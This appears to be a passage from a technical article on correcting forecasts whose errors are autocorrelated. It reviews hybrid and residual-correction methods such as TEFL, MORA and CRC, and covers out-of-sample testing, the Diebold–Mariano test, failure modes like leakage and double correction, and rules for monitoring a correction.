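| Series and test period | ARIMA | Neural network alone | Hybrid | Hybrid's gain over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
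| Sunspots, 35 years | 217 | 205 | 187 | 14% |
| Sunspots, 67 years | 306 | 351 | 280 | 8% |
| Lynx, 14 years | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.0172 | 16% |
| Pound–dollar rate, one year (× 10⁻⁵) | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4% |

The hybrid is the most accurate method in every row, but the test periods are short. With 14 forecasts, two equally accurate methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would differ in measured accuracy by as much as the methods in the lynx test nearly half the time.

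Taskaya-Temizel and Casey replied in 2005 with *A comparative study of autoregressive neural network hybrids*. They combined linear autoregressive models with neural networks on nine data sets and found that the combination could do significantly worse than its components. They objected to the assumption that a series splits into a linear part and a nonlinear part that can be modelled one after the other. If demand above 200 falls back quickly the next day while demand below 200 persists, a linear model fits a compromise between the two, and its error depends on which side of 200 demand was. A network trained on demand itself could learn this rule, but one trained only on the residuals doesn't have the level of demand as an input.

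Zhang's method is also harder to apply to modern base models because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it works only if the base model is too simple to overfit. A corrector trained on the residuals of a large, overfitted network learns patterns that don't recur.

### Learning the autocorrelation together with the network

Sun and colleagues avoided the separate second stage by making the autocorrelation coefficient ρ one of the network's weights. They started from the same algebra as Cochrane–Orcutt. If f(t) is the network's forecast for time t and its errors follow a first-order process, then

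y(t) − ρy(t−1) = f(t) − ρf(t−1) + u(t)

where u(t) is white noise. Alternating between estimating the network and estimating ρ failed, so they changed the procedure in three ways:

1. They let the training algorithm adjust ρ and the other weights at the same time, with ρ starting at zero and a squashing function keeping it between −1 and 1.
2. They replaced the difference between two network outputs with a single output, which is easier to train.
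3. They gave the network inputs of the same form as its target, so that it predicts y(t) − ρy(t−1) from y(t−1) − ρy(t−2) and so on, back through 60 steps.

To get a forecast of y(t), the forecaster adds ρy(t−1) back.

The last two steps change nothing for a linear model without a constant. They do change the result for a neural network, because applying a nonlinear function to a difference generally doesn't give the same result as applying it to each value and then subtracting. For example, if the function is a square, the values are 2 and 1, and ρ is 0.5, then squaring first gives 2² − 0.5 × 1² = 3.5, while subtracting first gives (2 − 0.5 × 1)² = 2.25. The final method therefore trains a new network on partial changes in the series (full changes if ρ = 1) instead of modeling the original network's errors.

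The table gives their average reductions in error over 17 datasets and, as an example, the errors on a road traffic dataset. The error measure is the root mean squared error relative to that of always forecasting the test-period mean.

| Network | Design | Average reduction | Traffic error before | Traffic error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Running memory, updated at each step | 32.4% | 0.494 | 0.364 |
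| TCN | Filters that slide along the series | 25.3% | 0.466 | 0.368 |
| TPA | LSTM plus learned weights on past patterns | 15.1% | 0.356 | 0.352 |
| Convolutional Transformer | Learned weights on past steps | 15.0% | 0.465 | 0.371 |
| DSANet | Filters plus learned links between series | 7.1% | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| AGCRN | Running memory plus a learned map of sensors | 5.8% | 0.333 | 0.334 |

On traffic, the three networks with large errors improved by 20% or more, and the other three barely changed.

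A few datasets with strong trends inflate the average gains. On daily economic and financial series, the LSTM's relative error fell from 0.889 to 0.043. An error of 0.889 is little better than the error from always forecasting the mean, so the unadjusted network had failed, probably because the series had moved outside the range of its training data. Predicting partial changes avoids that problem, and taking ordinary differences would have helped too. Without the six datasets from the M4 forecasting competition and the exchange rates, the LSTM's average gain is 17%. For four combinations of network and dataset, Sun and colleagues also tried fixed values of ρ from −1 to 1. The learned ρ came close to the best fixed value and beat ρ = 1, so learning ρ has some benefit beyond plain differencing.

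On the traffic data, LSTMs with more units gained less from the adjustment and learned a smaller ρ. A small LSTM leaves persistent patterns in its errors that ρ can capture, while a larger one learns more of those patterns itself. The adjustment therefore partly does what a better model would do, with less computation.

Sun and colleagues propose critical values of 0.857, 0.928 and 0.984. These are quantiles of their own unadjusted runs, not thresholds from a test against zero, so including worse networks would have raised them. Sun and colleagues also infer that adjusting a model at 0.928 would improve it 95% of the time, but the quantiles don't measure how often the adjustment helps.

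They chose this approach because they thought no exact threshold could be calculated for neural networks. But a forecaster doesn't need a threshold specific to the network if she uses one-step errors on data not used in training. For 3,500 hourly test errors, the usual white-noise band is ±0.033, subject to the caveat about changing variance.

### Feeding back the errors of long forecasts

The neural network forecasters in current research usually predict many steps at once, such as the next 96. TEFL, a method by Huang and colleagues, corrects these forecasts using the model's own past errors. Their theory assumes a forecaster that uses only the latest observation, but they test the method on trained networks.

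The method can only use errors that are already known when the model issues a new forecast. For a 96-step forecast, the latest one with all its errors known was issued 96 steps ago, and TEFL uses all 96 of its errors. Huang and colleagues compared this choice with two others, the last 96 one-step errors and the errors that the last 96 forecasts made for the current moment. On 15-minute data from Chinese electricity transformers, the average MSE over five base models was 0.329 without correction, 0.325 with either alternative and 0.304 with TEFL's choice. The errors that past forecasts made for the current moment sometimes worked better at horizons of 336 and 720 steps, probably because they are the most recent.

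Huang and colleagues argue that one-step errors are a poor guide to errors 50 steps ahead. Their use of 96 errors may also have helped because 96 steps of 15-minute data cover exactly one day. The errors therefore show how far off the model was at each time of day, and a corrector could use them as it would a seasonal lag.

The corrector itself is small:

corrected path = base path + ReLU(εW₁)W₂

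where ε is the row of H past errors for one series, W₁ is a table of weights with H rows and 64 columns, W₂ is one with 64 rows and H columns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This "low-rank" design, borrowed from a technique for fine-tuning language models cheaply, squeezes the errors through 64 numbers to save weights. At a horizon of 720 it needs 92,160 weights, while a full table would need 518,400. At a horizon of 96, however, it needs 12,288, which is more than the 9,216 of a full table. Such a corrector would be absurd for the electricity forecaster's 100 errors, but it is feasible for datasets with tens of thousands of time steps. Two more elaborate correctors did worse in most cases, and the largest made the forecasts on one of the transformer datasets less accurate than no correction.

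The base model first trains alone for three passes through the data, with a penalty on errors that look like white noise. The penalty is based on spectral flatness, which is calculated by splitting the errors into waves of different frequencies, measuring the power in each, and dividing the geometric mean of the powers by their ordinary mean. Four equal powers of 1 give a flatness of 1, while powers of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.25. A finite sample of white noise scores about 0.56 on average, because its measured powers are uneven. Low flatness means structured errors, so the penalty pushes the base model to leave predictable errors for the corrector to remove. The base model and the corrector then train together for up to 12 passes.

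The table compares training methods to show how much deliberately making errors more predictable contributes. It gives the reduction in MSE relative to the uncorrected models, averaged over five base models, three datasets and four horizons.

| Training method | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|
| Finish the base model, freeze it, then train the corrector | 2.4% |
| Train both together from the start | 6.6% |
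| Two phases, without the penalty | 4.3% |
| Two phases, with the penalty | 7.4% |

Training the base model and the corrector together from the start, with no warm-up and no penalty, gives most of the gain. The penalty mainly makes up for a loss that the warm-up causes. The first row is the closest to a true second-stage correction, and its gain is by far the smallest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the corrector trains on errors from the base model's own training data, and in some settings it did worse than no correction. Training the corrector on errors from later data might have closed some of the gap. But joint training also changes the base model, so the 7.4% doesn't measure how much a finished model's errors could be reduced.

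TEFL lowered the average MSE on all ten datasets, from 3.4% on the euro–dollar exchange rate to 18.1% on plant transpiration. Gains were larger for weaker base models. On the second transformer dataset at 720 steps, TEFL reduced the MSE of DLinear, a simple linear model, by 25% and that of TimeFilter, a recent network, by 3%.

Feedback should help most when conditions change after training, because the errors then stay on one side of zero. Huang and colleagues tested this on three datasets. When they added 30 artificial shocks that each faded over about 190 steps, the gains from feedback rose from 6–9% to 9–13%. When they made the second half of each series drift upwards, reaching two standard deviations by the end, the gains were 16–26%. But in the drift test they switched off a standard normalisation step that adjusts each forecast to the recent level of the series. A model with that step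 would have followed much of the drift without correction, so the test overstates the gain for most users.

In effect, TEFL uses a longer history, because the errors of the older forecast depend on the 96 values before it. To test whether this explains the gain, Huang and colleagues gave the base models a window of 192 steps instead of 96. In most cases, these models were still less accurate than TEFL with a window of 96. TEFL also kept an advantage with windows of up to 720 steps.

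### Predictable errors that come from averaging

Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, train a second network on the errors of the first. Both are iTransformers, a network design that learns which series in a dataset matter for one another. The first network forecasts the next 96 or more steps from every starting point in the training data, so each moment has many overlapping forecasts. Averaging these forecasts and subtracting the actual values gives one residual per moment. The second network learns to predict the next stretch of residuals from the last 96, and the final forecast is the first network's forecast minus a fraction α of the predicted residuals.

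They give two pieces of evidence that the residuals have a learnable structure. The Ljung–Box test rejects white noise on all eight datasets, and the autocorrelations start high and decline slowly over 40 lags. But averaging overlapping forecasts can produce this pattern even when each forecast is perfect. For a random walk and a 96-step horizon, the averaged error is

u(t) + (95/96)u(t−1) + (94/96)u(t−2) + … + (1/96)u(t−95)

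Its autocorrelation is 0.98 at lag 1 and still 0.41 at lag 40. The effect depends on how persistent the series is. For a first-order autoregressive series with φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation of the averaged errors is 0.89 at lag 1 but below 0.01 at lag 40. Averaging could therefore account for all of the reported pattern in the exchange rates, which behave much like random walks. In series that return quickly to a daily cycle, the slow decline must come from something else as well. Computing the errors separately for each horizon would have shown how much of the decline has other causes.

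Averaging also creates a target that is easy to predict but doesn't help correct new forecasts. In the random-walk case, old shocks make up 97% of the variance of the next averaged error, so a second network could predict it almost perfectly. But a new forecast starts from the latest value, which already includes those shocks, so its error contains only new shocks.

Biswas and colleagues then test whether the order of the residuals matters by shuffling them in time, which destroys any autocorrelation, and training the second network on the shuffled series. If the network had learned much from the original order, its errors should be far larger after shuffling. In the typical setting, its MSE was only about 8% higher, and in 7 of 32 settings it was lower. They take the test as support for learnable structure because corrections trained on shuffled residuals made the final forecasts worse.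 But the small difference in the second network's MSE suggests that it learned little from the order.

The reported gains are also too large for the method as described. Biswas and colleagues set α to 0.05, so even perfect predictions of the errors would leave 95% of each error and cut the MSE by 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. They report cuts of up to 96%. On exchange rates at 96 steps, the MSE falls from 0.086 to 0.004. To produce that drop with α = 0.05, the second network's predictions would have to be about 16 times as large as the errors they were meant to predict.

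Their comparison of α values supports the same conclusion. With both networks fixed, the corrected MSE is a quadratic function of α, so three values determine the curve. For electricity at 96 steps, the MSE is 0.148 with no correction, 0.062 at α = 0.7 and 0.114 at α = 1. The curve through these points gives 0.132 at α = 0.05, but the reported value is 0.017. Something other than the correction must have produced most of the improvement, such as actual values leaking into the test forecasts or a difference in how the errors were scored. Until someone finds the cause, the results are not evidence that error correction can work this well.

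### Correcting from the base model's own inputs

In *MORA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) correct trained forecasters without using their past errors. They first examined nine forecasters on eight datasets, splitting each forecast's sequence of errors into cosine waves, and found that a few slow waves contain much of the squared error. On weather data, the slowest eight of 96 waves contain roughly 80% of it for each of three forecasters. This alone doesn't show that the errors are avoidable. Even the best possible forecast of a random walk makes errors that tend to drift further from zero with each step, and the slowest eight waves would contain about 97% of the squared error.

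Their linear probe is stronger evidence. For each forecaster, they ran a regression to predict the average error over the coming path from the eight slowest waves in the input history, then sorted the test cases by the regression's prediction. Groups with higher predicted errors generally had higher actual errors, so the inputs contained information about errors that the forecaster had not used. By the orthogonality property, these forecasters were not computing the conditional mean given their inputs.

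As with a correction based on the last error, a correction proportional to the probe's prediction can remove a share ρ² of the variance of the average error, where ρ is the correlation between the prediction and the average error. If ρ is 0.3 and the average error accounts for half of the MSE, the correction lowers the MSE by 0.09 × 0.5 = 4.5%.

The full method, also called MORA, doesn't predict errors directly. It works as follows:

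1. It divides the forecast path into up to 64 segments and estimates the average value of the series in each. Some estimates are simple extrapolations, such as holding the last value or repeating the last cycle, and others come from a regression on features of the history.
2. It compares these estimates with the averages of the base forecast.
3. It turns the differences into a smooth adjustment, which it shrinks where the estimates have been unreliable.

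The base model stays unchanged, and the corrector stays fixed once the analyst has fitted it.

Li and colleagues tested MORA on six forecasters, 12 datasets and four horizons, 288 settings in all, and it reduced the MSE in 96.2% of them. The average reduction was 7.2% on eight datasets with long horizons and 28.1% on four traffic datasets with short ones. Weaker models again gained more. On the long horizons, DLinear improved by 14.9% and TimeFilter by 4.4%.

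A simpler corrector did nearly as well as MORA in some cases. On three datasets with TimeFilter as the base, a direct regression of the errors on the same features lowered the MSE from 0.313 to 0.300 (MORA reached 0.304), from 0.153 to 0.150 (MORA 0.148) and from 0.199 to 0.181 (MORA 0.173). Rescaling the base forecasts without using the history gave no improvement, so the gains come from the history and not from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

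MORA uses some information from outside the input window. Its regression includes the time of day and week, and it can use daily and weekly patterns estimated from the whole training set. The traffic data have a reading every five minutes, so a window of 96 readings covers only eight hours. A forecaster limited to those eight hours has no information about typical traffic at a given time on a Tuesday, so MORA's extra information probably explains part of the 28.1%.

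This is clearest in their tests on Chronos-2, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5, three forecasters pretrained on large collections of time series so that users can apply them to new data without further training. MORA lowered the forecasters' MSE by an average of 24.0% over eight datasets with an input window of 96 steps, but by only 6.9% with 512 steps. The table shows the MSE on the first transformer dataset, one of those where the gain shrank most.

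| Model | 96 steps | 96 steps, corrected | 512 steps | 512 steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.387 | 0.338 |
| Sundial | 0.537 | 0.369 | 0.366 | 0.338 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.875 | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.341 |

On this dataset, a longer window improved the pretrained models about as much as the corrector did. A window of 96 steps covers one day, while 512 steps cover more than five. Most of the 24.0% gain therefore reflects the short window rather than a flaw in how the models use their inputs. All three models accept windows longer than 512 steps, so the remaining gain might shrink further.

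The corrected errors at 96 steps are also nearly the same for all three models, although TimesFM's uncorrected MSE was 63% higher than Sundial's. When the base forecast is poor, the corrected forecast comes mostly from MORA's own estimates.

The 6.9% gain that remains at 512 steps has at least two possible sources. The pretrained models may still use their inputs imperfectly, as the probe suggests. MORA also has an advantage because Li and colleagues fitted it to each dataset's training data but used the pretrained models as released. Fine-tuning the base model on the same data would show how much of the gain comes from this advantage. A forecaster who uses a pretrained model should therefore lengthen its input window before adding a corrector, and measure the corrector's gain against the improved forecasts.

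## Checking that the correction works and keeps working

A correction can reduce errors on the data used to build it and still make later forecasts worse. The electricity forecaster therefore has to test it on days that were not used to build either the model or the correction.

### Three periods

She splits her record, in time order, into training, correction and test periods. She fits the base model on the training period, uses it to forecast the correction period, and estimates the correction from its errors there. Then she compares corrected and uncorrected forecasts on the test period. Suppose her 100 errors come from the correction period and the test period has another 100 days.

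In the test period she uses rolling-origin evaluation, so each forecast relies only on data available on the day it is made. She may re-estimate b as she goes, as she would in daily use. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes an expanding window, which keeps all past data and suits short series, from a rolling window, which drops the oldest data. She also leaves out any four-step forecast made in one period for a day in a later one.

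She should compare at least four candidates. The table gives their expected test MSE if the errors have no bias and follow the first-order process. It uses a linear corrector on the last ten errors in place of a learned one.

| Candidate | Estimated from the 100 errors | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 25 |
| Mean shift | The average error | 26 |
| First-order correction | One coefficient | 16.2 |
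| Learned corrector | Ten coefficients | 17.6 |

The mean shift does worse because the average of 100 such errors has a variance of 1. If she tries several learned correctors, she should choose among them on the last part of the correction period, because a corrector chosen for having the best score on the test period will look better than it is.

The comparison should include simple candidates, because a corrector that works on one dataset can fail on another. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, fitted a corrector to DLinear's errors on held-out data. It improved the forecasts by 7.5% on one transformer dataset and made them 5.2% worse on weather data. DLinear's errors were autocorrelated on all five datasets they examined, but a regression on summary statistics of the input window could not predict those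 errors. Autocorrelated errors therefore don't guarantee that a corrector that uses the input history will help.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a useless correction will beat the base forecast on about half of all test periods. The standard test for whether a difference in accuracy could be chance comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It uses the loss difference

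d(t) = (base error)² − (corrected error)²

which is positive on days when the correction helped. The statistic is the average of d(t) divided by its standard error, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Any other measure of cost can replace the square. The errors may be biased, autocorrelated or far from normal, and those of the two forecasts may be correlated with each other.

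*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) averages two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953, and the errors of this average have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.54. Adding half of each error to the next month's forecast lowers the MSE from 150 to 103, or 31%. The twelve monthly loss differences average 46.5 with a standard error of 30, so the test statistic is only 1.55, and more than half of the total gain comes from April. The coefficient of 0.5 also nearly matches the autocorrelation in those same twelve months, so this isn't a test on fresh data.

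The standard error of 30 assumes that the loss differences are uncorrelated with one another. In the running example they are not, although the forecasts look only one step ahead. With b = 0.6, the loss difference is

d(t) = 0.36e(t−1)² + 1.2e(t−1)u(t)

The first term is large when the last base error was large, and large base errors come in runs, so the correction's gains also cluster. If the shocks are normal, d(t) has a mean of 9, a variance of 738 and an autocorrelation of 0.36ᵏ at lag k. Over 100 days, ignoring the autocorrelation gives a standard error of 2.7 and a statistic of about 3.3, but the correct standard error is 4.0, which lowers the statistic to about 2.3. Even though the correction removes 36% of the MSE, the forecaster would get a significant result in only about 62% of 100-day tests. She would need about 150 days for an 80% chance of one.

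The usual formula for the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √([γ(0) + 2γ(1) + … + 2γ(h−1)] / T)

where d̄ is the average loss difference and γ(k) its autocovariance at lag k. The sum stops at h − 1 because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes, the errors of ideal h-step forecasts are unrelated beyond that lag. But a forecaster who is testing a correction for autocorrelated errors already knows that her base forecast is not ideal. For one-step forecasts the formula includes no autocovariances at all and would give her the misleading 3.3. An alternative estimator described there includes lags up to the fourth root of T, which is three lags for 100 errors. Three lags at full weight would recover nearly all of the missing variance.

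The test is unreliable when persistence is strong. If φ is 0.9, the correction removes 81% of the MSE, but the statistic over 100 days is only about 1.9, lower than for φ = 0.6. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test loses power as the loss differences become more autocorrelated, and that beyond some point it rejects equal accuracy even when the forecasts are equally accurate. In their example, the test does not distinguish a first-order autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation from a constant forecast of 2%, although the constant is less accurate at short horizons. They suggest checking whether the loss differences behave almost like a random walk before relying on the result.

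Short records of multi-step forecasts cause another problem. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, find that the estimated variance under the square root is often negative. The airline data show how easily this happens. Their loss differences have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.54, so including a single lag would already give a negative variance. A common adjustment for small samples, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment, multiplies the statistic by

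√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares it with a t-distribution. The factor is 0.96 for 100 four-step forecasts but only 0.42 for 20 forecasts made twelve months ahead.

The test also assumes that the accuracy gap is stable. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, prove that when the gap changes over time, the test rejects too rarely and can miss real differences. A plot of the running total of d(t) shows whether the gain built up steadily or came from one good month.

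### The autocorrelation of the corrected errors

She should also recompute the ACF on the corrected errors. If the base errors follow a first-order process, the corrected errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of

(φ − b)(1 − bφ) / (1 + b² − 2bφ)

The table shows the result for φ = 0.6.

| Coefficient b | MSE | Lag-1 autocorrelation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 18.25 | 0.34 |
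| 0.6 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18.25 | −0.19 |
| 1.2 | 25 | −0.17 |
| 1.67 | 44.4 | 0 |

A positive autocorrelation after correction means that b is too small. A new negative autocorrelation means she is over-correcting. She adds more of the last error than persists, so the next error tends to have the opposite sign. The coefficients 0.3 and 0.9 give the same MSE, so she can only tell which way to move b from the sign of the autocorrelation.

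The last row shows that a correction can leave white errors and still make the forecasts worse. With b = 1/φ = 1.67, the corrected errors are exactly white noise, but their MSE is 78% higher than with no correction. Adding random numbers to forecasts whose errors are already white also leaves the errors white but makes the forecasts less accurate. An overfitted model can also have white errors and forecast poorly. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that such a model's errors on new data typically have no autocorrelation. She therefore has to check both the MSE and the ACF.

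### A corrector with a gate

A corrector with many adjustable numbers needs a rule for when not to act. CRC, the method of Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Safe Residual Correction for Multivariate Time Series*, chooses where to act on validation data, which come between the training and test data. It is a history-fed corrector that also receives the base forecast. It works as follows:

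1. A neural network turns the recent history of each series, and of the series most correlated with it, into features. Plain statistics such as the variance and autocorrelation of the window join them.
2. A ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) predicts the base model's errors from these features, and a small neural network predicts what the regression misses.
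3. A cap, set on the validation data, limits the size of the network's adjustments.
4. For each series and each step of the horizon, the gate compares three options on the validation data: the base forecast, the base plus the regression, and the base plus both parts. It keeps the best, but returns to the base forecast unless the improvement exceeds a small margin.

The choices then stay fixed. A further rule applies the network's adjustment only where it is in the same direction as the remaining error. That error is unknown when a forecast is issued, so Xie and colleagues also use held-out data to decide where the adjustment applies.

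CRC was tested on seven datasets with DLinear and three neural networks (PatchTST, TimesNet and TimeXer). The table gives the percentage reduction in MSE for all 28 pairs of dataset and model, averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 4.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
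| Transformer 1, 15-minute | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Transformer 2, 15-minute | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 17.3 | 13.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Traffic | 21.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Weather | 10.1 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

CRC lowered the MSE in 26 of the 28 pairs, by 4.4% on average, but half of the pairs improved by less than about 2%. Averaging over horizons also hides some increases in error. On the first hourly dataset, for example, CRC raised DLinear's MSE by 2.3% at 720 steps.

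To isolate the gate's effect, Xie and colleagues also applied the correction everywhere in three settings.

| Setting | Base MSE | Applied everywhere | Gated, regression only | Gated, full CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1 hourly, DLinear, 96 steps | 0.3962 | 0.4665 | 0.3941 | 0.3780 |
| Transformer 1 hourly, DLinear, 336 steps | 0.4874 | 0.6328 | 0.4920 | 0.4612 |
| Weather, TimesNet, 96 steps | 0.1685 | 0.1803 | 0.1626 | 0.1408 |

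Without the gate, the correction raised the MSE by 18%, 30% and 7% in three settings. With it, the same kind of correction lowered the MSE by 5%, 5% and 16%. In the first setting, across three random seeds for training the corrector, the gated MSE averaged 0.3785 and hardly varied, while the ungated MSE averaged 0.4936. The size of the gated gain is less certain than this suggests, because the paper's full results list an MSE of 0.3873 for the same dataset, model and horizon, which is a gain of 2% instead of 5%.

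The paper also reports how often the correction did no harm, counting each combination of series and horizon step separately. In the first setting, the share in the test period was 8% without the gate and 80% with it. On the validation data, the share with the gate is 100% by construction, since the base forecast is always one of the options. About a fifth of the combinations thus got worse in the test period although none had on the validation data. The first version, from December 2025, promised a guarantee against degradation. The 2026 revision calls the share a diagnostic and says that a change in conditions may require refitting the gate.

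### How corrections fail

The table quantifies six failures, each based on the running example or a small change to it. The last column shows what to look for in the ACF.

| Failure | MSE without correction | MSE with correction | Lag-1 autocorrelation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient learned from in-sample residuals | 25 | 48 | +0.78 |
| Future data leaked into the fitting (true errors white) | 25 | 37.5 | −0.17 |
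| One outlier of 50 in 100 days | 50 | 50 | −0.30 |
| ρ falls from 0.6 to 0 | 25 | 34 | −0.44 |
| The supplier starts correcting too | 16 | 21.8 | −0.44 |
| Demand reacts against the forecast | 25 | 17.6 | −0.30 |

For the first row, suppose an overfitted model fits each training day with the average demand over that day and its two neighbours, but forecasts the long-run mean for any new day. Because each fitted value contains part of the day it is fitting, the training residuals have a standard deviation of 2.3 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.53, compared with 5 and 0.60 for the errors on new days. A forecaster who learned b from the residuals would subtract about half of the last error when she should add 0.6 of it. Xie and colleagues seem to have fitted their corrector partly on the base model's training data, which may help explain why it did so badly without the gate.

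The second row comes from smoothing. If the errors are white noise and she replaces each past error with a centred three-day average before fitting, yesterday's smoothed value contains a third of today's error, so the correction appears to cut the MSE by a third. In real use, today's error isn't available yet, so she can only average the last two errors, and adding that average to the forecast raises the MSE by half. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about the same mistake when analysts normalise or decompose a whole series before splitting it. They also describe a one-day-ahead model that uses full-day statistics and so can't run until midnight, which means people who work from nine to five don't see the forecast until the day it covers.

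Tests of models that update as data arrive have leaked information in a less obvious way. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, show that with a four-step horizon, earlier studies scored each forecast on three steps they had already used to update the model. To avoid this leak, a model has to wait for the outcomes before it updates on them, and *Unmix Drift* (2026) reviews several methods that work within this limit. *Act Now* (2024) reports that without the leak, updating a model online may make its forecasts worse. Tests of pretrained forecasters can also leak, through the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which the largest version of one such model, Moirai, had an average percentage error 34 points lower when its training data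 overlapped with the test data.

An outlier makes the next day's corrected forecast worse. If someone mistypes a reading and creates an error of 50, the correction adds 30 to the next forecast, which adds 900 to the squared error. The correction normally reduces squared error by 9 a day, so one such outlier cancels 100 days of gains. The large positive error followed by a large negative one also lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation, which looks like over-correction until she plots the errors.

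If persistence falls while she keeps b = 0.6, the MSE can rise by up to 36% (fourth row). Liu and Vasnev describe re-estimating the coefficient each period from past errors, but such an estimate adapts slowly. If ρ was 0.6 for 100 days and has been zero for the last 50, the coefficient estimated from all 150 days is still about 0.4, which raises the MSE by 16%.

Correcting twice often follows an unannounced change. Suppose her supplier begins adding 0.6 of the last error to its forecasts. The errors she receives are now white, and her own correction only adds noise. If she calculates the errors from an old copy of the supplier's model instead, the two corrections add up to b = 1.2 and the MSE returns to 25. A related mistake is to feed back the error of the corrected forecast instead of the base forecast. The MSE is then 18.4 instead of 16, and the corrected forecast's errors have an autocorrelation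 of 0.36 at lag 2 and none at lag 1.

The last row applies when people act on the forecast. Suppose that for each gigawatt-hour added to the forecast, the company pays customers to use half a gigawatt-hour less. A correction of 3 gigawatt-hours then moves the error by 4.5, so the forecaster over-corrects even with the right φ. If demand moves towards the forecast instead, as when a shop promotes what it expects to sell, the lag-1 autocorrelation is +0.30. These forecasts look more accurate than they are because they help bring about the outcomes they predict.

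### Monitoring, shrinking and switching off

Monitoring accuracy alone is a slow way to detect that the correction has stopped working. After ρ falls to zero, the forecaster needs about 100 days to detect the loss in MSE four times out of five, but only about 35 days to detect the change from the lag-1 autocorrelation of the corrected errors.

Using a smaller b from the start limits the damage if ρ falls. If she thinks ρ could take several values, the b with the lowest expected MSE is their probability-weighted average. With an 80% chance that ρ stays at 0.6 and a 20% chance that it drops to zero, the best b is 0.48. Compared with b = 0.6, this raises MSE by 0.36 if ρ stays at 0.6 and lowers it by 3.2 if ρ drops to zero.

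A gate can make this adjustment continuously. Kim and colleagues combine the base forecast with those of a fixed corrector and one that keeps learning. Once an outcome is known, they multiply each forecast's weight by a factor that gets smaller as its loss gets larger. In a simple version with two forecasts, each factor could be exp(−0.01 × squared error). If the corrected forecasts have an MSE of 16 and the base forecasts 25, the weight on the correction rises from 50% to about 94% in 30 days. A weight of 94% on a correction of 0.6 is the same as b = 0.56, so the gate shrinks the correction. But a gate that adds up all past losses reverses slowly. After 100 days in which the correction helped, this one would need 100 days in which it hurt by the same amount to return to equal weights, unless it discounts old losses.

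Across 28 pairs of datasets and models, their combination was never more than 0.15% worse than the base forecast at the main horizon and was up to 11.5% better. On the load forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones, it lowered the MSE in all seven, while single correctors raised it by up to 102% where the published forecast was most accurate. These measured results are not guarantees, and they depended on which outcome the correctors learned from. Operators publish a provisional load figure first and a settled one months later. When the correctors learned from the provisional figure, forecasts of the settled one improved in only four of the seven zones.

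A forecaster with one series and one coefficient can follow simpler rules:

1. Store the base forecast, the correction and the final forecast separately, before the outcome is known. *TS-Arena* (2025), a public platform for comparing forecasters, requires submission in advance for the same reason, since it makes leakage impossible.
2. Cap the error that enters the correction at three standard deviations, here 15, and check the data whenever the cap applies. The outlier of 50 then costs 81 instead of 900.
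3. Every 50 days, calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation of the corrected errors. If it is below −0.28, halve b. If it is above 0.28, re-estimate b from recent errors. A complete loss of persistence triggers the first rule about 94% of the time. White errors trigger it by chance about once in six years, and a false alarm raises the MSE only from 16 to 18.25 until the next estimate.
4. Every 100 days, compare the two MSEs. If the base forecast was more accurate, set b to zero but keep calculating the correction without using it, and restore it only after it has beaten the base forecast over another 100 days.
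5. Set b to zero whenever the base model, its supplier or the definition of the outcome changes, and estimate it again from the new errors.
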